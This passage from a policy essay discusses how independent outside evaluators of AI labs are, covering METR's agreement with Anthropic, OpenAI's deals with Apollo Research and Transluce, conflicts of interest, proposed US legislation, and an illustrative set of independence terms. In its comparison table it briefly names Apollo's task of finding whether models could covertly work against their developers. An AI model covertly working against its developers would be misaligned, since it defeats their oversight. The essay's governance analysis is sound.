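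Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements, as thezvi and Mother Jones describe them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
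| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Examine risks, incidents and company practices | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with approved staff | Selected models, test results and safety documents, and conversations with approved researchers |
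| Publication | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. METR may publicly question a redaction if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

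Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Boise State Public Radio reported both views in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

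Apollo also may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true but embarrassing. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

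Employees may be afraid to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who read about the case may well say less.

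Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. This fits poorly with the standard reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, that evaluators should be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding.

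Embedded evaluators do not replace government institutes, because the company chooses them and can decline to renew their arrangement. But the METR agreement is a useful precedent for governments. If a nonprofit can get a developer to give up its veto over publication, a government should be able to ask for the same in its own agreements and publish the clause.

### Proposals for independence

Evaluators' rights have already improved considerably. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings. By October 2026, it was proposing that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits.

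Other evaluators have published rules for themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, refuses funding that depends on its results and keeps control of the analysis in its public reports, though developers may first identify confidential business information. In an open letter, a group of evaluators goes further and argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

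These rules are useful, but an evaluator cannot enforce them against a stronger partner. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Control of the analysis matters much less if the developer can block the report's publication.

Some proposals would therefore bring in a third party. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for choosing who develops a test, and recommends accreditation and help connecting evaluators with companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. One of their many co-authors is Chris Painter, the president of METR, who knows the work well. But evaluators also have an interest in how much auditing the rules require, so governments should not leave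 the standards to them alone.

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million for it, and let it license and oversee private auditors. The leading companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Transformer judged that the draft as a whole had little chance of passing in the current Congress. A smaller bill would put CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it.

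If CAISI licensed auditors, it would depend less on developers but would face new conflicts of interest. Auditors would want its approval much as drug companies want the FDA's, and CAISI staff might hope to work for the auditors later. The FDA's stricter rules on shares, gifts and recusal would then suit CAISI much better than they do now.

### The case against strict rules

The most practical objection to strict rules is that they would drive away the people who can do the work. An institute that refused anyone with recent ties to a developer could not have hired many of its best researchers. Long waiting periods after leaving the institute would deter others, as they might at the FDA. This is a good argument against blanket bans but a much weaker one against recusal, which keeps a former Anthropic researcher off tests of Anthropic's models while letting her work on tests of other developers'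 models.

Developers might also respond to demanding terms by withholding their models. AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak because OpenAI gave it access to the model. However, an institute's rules on its own staff's shares, board seats and job negotiations place no demands on the developer, so they should not reduce the institute's access. Terms on publication and contact with employees are harder to negotiate, but a developer's initial refusal may not be final. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks continued. If the American and British institutes asked for the same minimum terms, a developer would also find it harder to favour the more lenient one.

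Delay is a fair concern because outside evaluators often get little time with a model. Most of the rules take time only once, when an employee joins or the parties sign an agreement. But a second reviewer adds time to every test, so an institute could reserve that step for tests of the most dangerous capabilities.

Independence matters even while the tests themselves are unreliable, because weak methods leave more to the tester's judgement, so there is more room for bias. Some critics might still call independence the wrong priority, since an honest tester with a poor test will mislead people. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting.

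Disclosure excludes nobody, but it may be a poor substitute for removing a conflict. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a speaker named Sah argued that disclosure, fines and several other common remedies rest largely on mistaken ideas about psychology and tend to fail or backfire. If she is right, an institute should remove conflicts where it can easily do so and rely on disclosure only for the rest. Developers may not object much to such rules, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

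### An illustrative set of terms

The terms below are illustrative and do not come from any existing agreement. They would suit an institute that approves nothing, tests models with the developers' consent and takes part in research consortia. The time periods are guesses at what would be practical.

1. **Consortia.** Institute staff may advise a consortium that another body runs, but may not vote on its spending. In a consortium that the institute runs, companies advise and the institute decides.
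2. **Outside roles.** No employee may be a director, officer or paid adviser of a developer, a convener or a firm that evaluates models.
3. **Shares.** New employees sell any shares in developers within six months. Until then, or if they cannot sell, they stay out of tests of that developer's models and its close competitors' models.
4. **Former and future employers.** An employee does not test a former employer's models for one year. She reports any approach about a job with a developer and stops testing its models at once. The institute publishes a yearly list of moves between its staff and developers.
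5. **Confidentiality.** Staff may discuss a model freely with its developer, but not in a consortium. The institute may warn other developers about a dangerous technique without naming the model.
6. **Separate conclusions.** Someone who did not advise the developer writes the overall conclusion of each test. The institute publishes its reasons for any exception.
7. **Publication.** The institute publishes a summary within 60 days of a model's release. The developer may request redactions only for trade secrets, personal data or dangerous details, and the institute decides. No other government office may change the findings.
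8. **Payment.** The institute accepts only the model access and computing power that a test needs.
9. **Developers' employees.** They may speak to testers in private, and the developer agrees not to punish them for it.
10. **Reduced access.** Each summary states what the institute asked for and did not get. If a developer withdraws from testing, the institute announces it within 14 days.
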